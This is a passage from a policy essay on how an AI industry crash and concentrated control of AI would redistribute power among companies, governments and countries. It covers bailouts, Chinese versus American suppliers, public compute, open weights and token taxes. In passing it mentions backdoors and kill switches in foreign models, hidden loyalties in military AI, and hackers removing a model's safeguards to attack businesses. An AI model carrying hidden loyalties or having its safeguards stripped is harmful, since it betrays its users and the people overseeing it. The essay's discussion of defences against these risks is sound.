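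In a crisis, a rich owner can obtain favours that would be hard to get in normal times. During the financial panic of October 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan organised rescues for several banks and brokers. As part of one rescue, U.S. Steel, which he had created, bought a large competitor, and President Theodore Roosevelt agreed not to oppose the deal. The country's dependence on one banker helped persuade Congress to create a public alternative, the Federal Reserve, in 1913, but that took six years, which is a long time in AI development.

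A government can do more harm than a company because it controls the police and the army. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models with a single letter. But voters can remove an elected government, and judges can overrule it, while the public has no such power over Meta. An elected government with working courts would therefore be the most accountable controller, and an autocratic government probably the least.

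These forms of control can merge. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) warns that governments could take over a few giant AI companies, or the companies could in effect take over governments. If a government owned half of a rescued developer and needed its models for defence, it might be unclear which controlled the other.

### Power between countries

A crash in the United States could shift power towards China. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American developers short of money would raise prices and rely more on defence contracts. Chinese companies could then sell cheaper models to developing countries, often together with data centres and networks. Each additional product would make switching suppliers more expensive.

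The article also assumed that AI progress was reaching a plateau, which progress in 2026 has disproved. Its argument about prices doesn't depend on that assumption, because poor countries may choose a cheap model even if a much better one exists. A stronger objection is that China has far less compute than the United States and would lose export customers in a worldwide slump. State funding might keep Chinese developers going, but it would not give them chips they can't buy.

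Chatham House warns that Chinese suppliers could include backdoors and kill switches. This risk is greater for cloud services and equipment than for open-weight models, because China cannot turn off a model that another country runs on its own computers. But the model may still contain hidden flaws, and the country would depend on China for better versions.

American suppliers can also cut off foreign users. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on Anthropic's best models would have had no say when the company withdrew them in June 2026.

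Countries that rent AI also find it harder to supervise. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) examines governments that use models they don't own. A tax office, for instance, can check a rented model's answers but may be unable to inspect its parameters or find out what the developer has changed. If only two developers remained, the office could not easily insist on better access.

Poor countries would have the least bargaining power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant called the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in richer countries. Payne cites historical research by Savas Karatasli that gives this worry some support. It found that gaps between countries widened in periods of intense conflict, even though Scheidel found that some wars reduced inequality within countries.

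A country without a frontier developer can still have influence. The Netherlands can restrict exports of ASML's machines, and South Korea makes most of the memory that AI chips need. A country that hosts a foreign data centre can threaten to cut off its power. Such threats work best when the developer has few alternatives, so a war that destroyed other sites would strengthen the remaining hosts for as long as their own sites survived.

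### Spreading control and its costs

Several countries could build public data centres, so that no single government or company controlled all the best hardware. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues support public AI infrastructure. Ten 100-megawatt sites would cost about $50 billion in total, including chips. Each could hold around 77,000 H100s, or 4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. One site would be plenty for running public services and training useful models, but far too little for a country to keep up with the frontier alone.

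The countries could pool their money instead, as they do at CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN costs about $1.5 billion a year, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in two weeks, so a shared frontier developer would need a far larger budget. Its members would also have to agree on who could use the models in a war.

Open-weight models are a cheaper way to spread access. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for European policymakers, concludes that they help prevent concentration but require stronger defences against misuse. Nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. In one scenario, hackers remove a model's safeguards and attack small businesses and local governments. The scenario illustrates how a release could go wrong but does not estimate the likelihood.

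Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the trade-off in restricting the best models to a few trusted organisations, which can reduce misuse but gives those organisations more power. According to the essay, neither extreme is likely to work well. A compromise might give courts, legislatures and outside researchers access to models that the public can't download, though every additional user would increase the risk of theft.

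Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose two more specific protections against coups. Independent experts would inspect military and government AI for hidden loyalties, and developers would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Inspections would delay new systems, and armies at war would resent the delay. A model that refuses illegal orders has to judge which orders are legal, and it could be wrong in a real emergency.

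Governments can redistribute money more easily than they can redistribute control. *Position* proposes a token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass one before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A 10% tax on OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion a year would raise at most $5 billion, or about $15 per American. It would do little at present and would hurt a developer that was already losing money. But the tax would already be in place if AI revenue grew enormously and gave the companies more money to lobby against it.

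People also need a way to challenge decisions that AI makes about them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that they be able to understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. Changing providers would help little if only two were left, so reviews by people would matter more. Public offices would have to keep enough trained staff to reverse the AI's decisions and to continue working if a supplier cut them off, but governments short of revenue would be tempted to cut those jobs.

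A financial crisis could make some of these measures easier to impose, because a developer that needs a rescue has little power to refuse conditions. In return for a loan, a government could require the developer to set aside a tenth of its compute for universities and public services. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, a tenth would have been about 174,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of one of the 100-megawatt public sites. The developer would have less compute for research and paying customers, so the government might have to lend it more.
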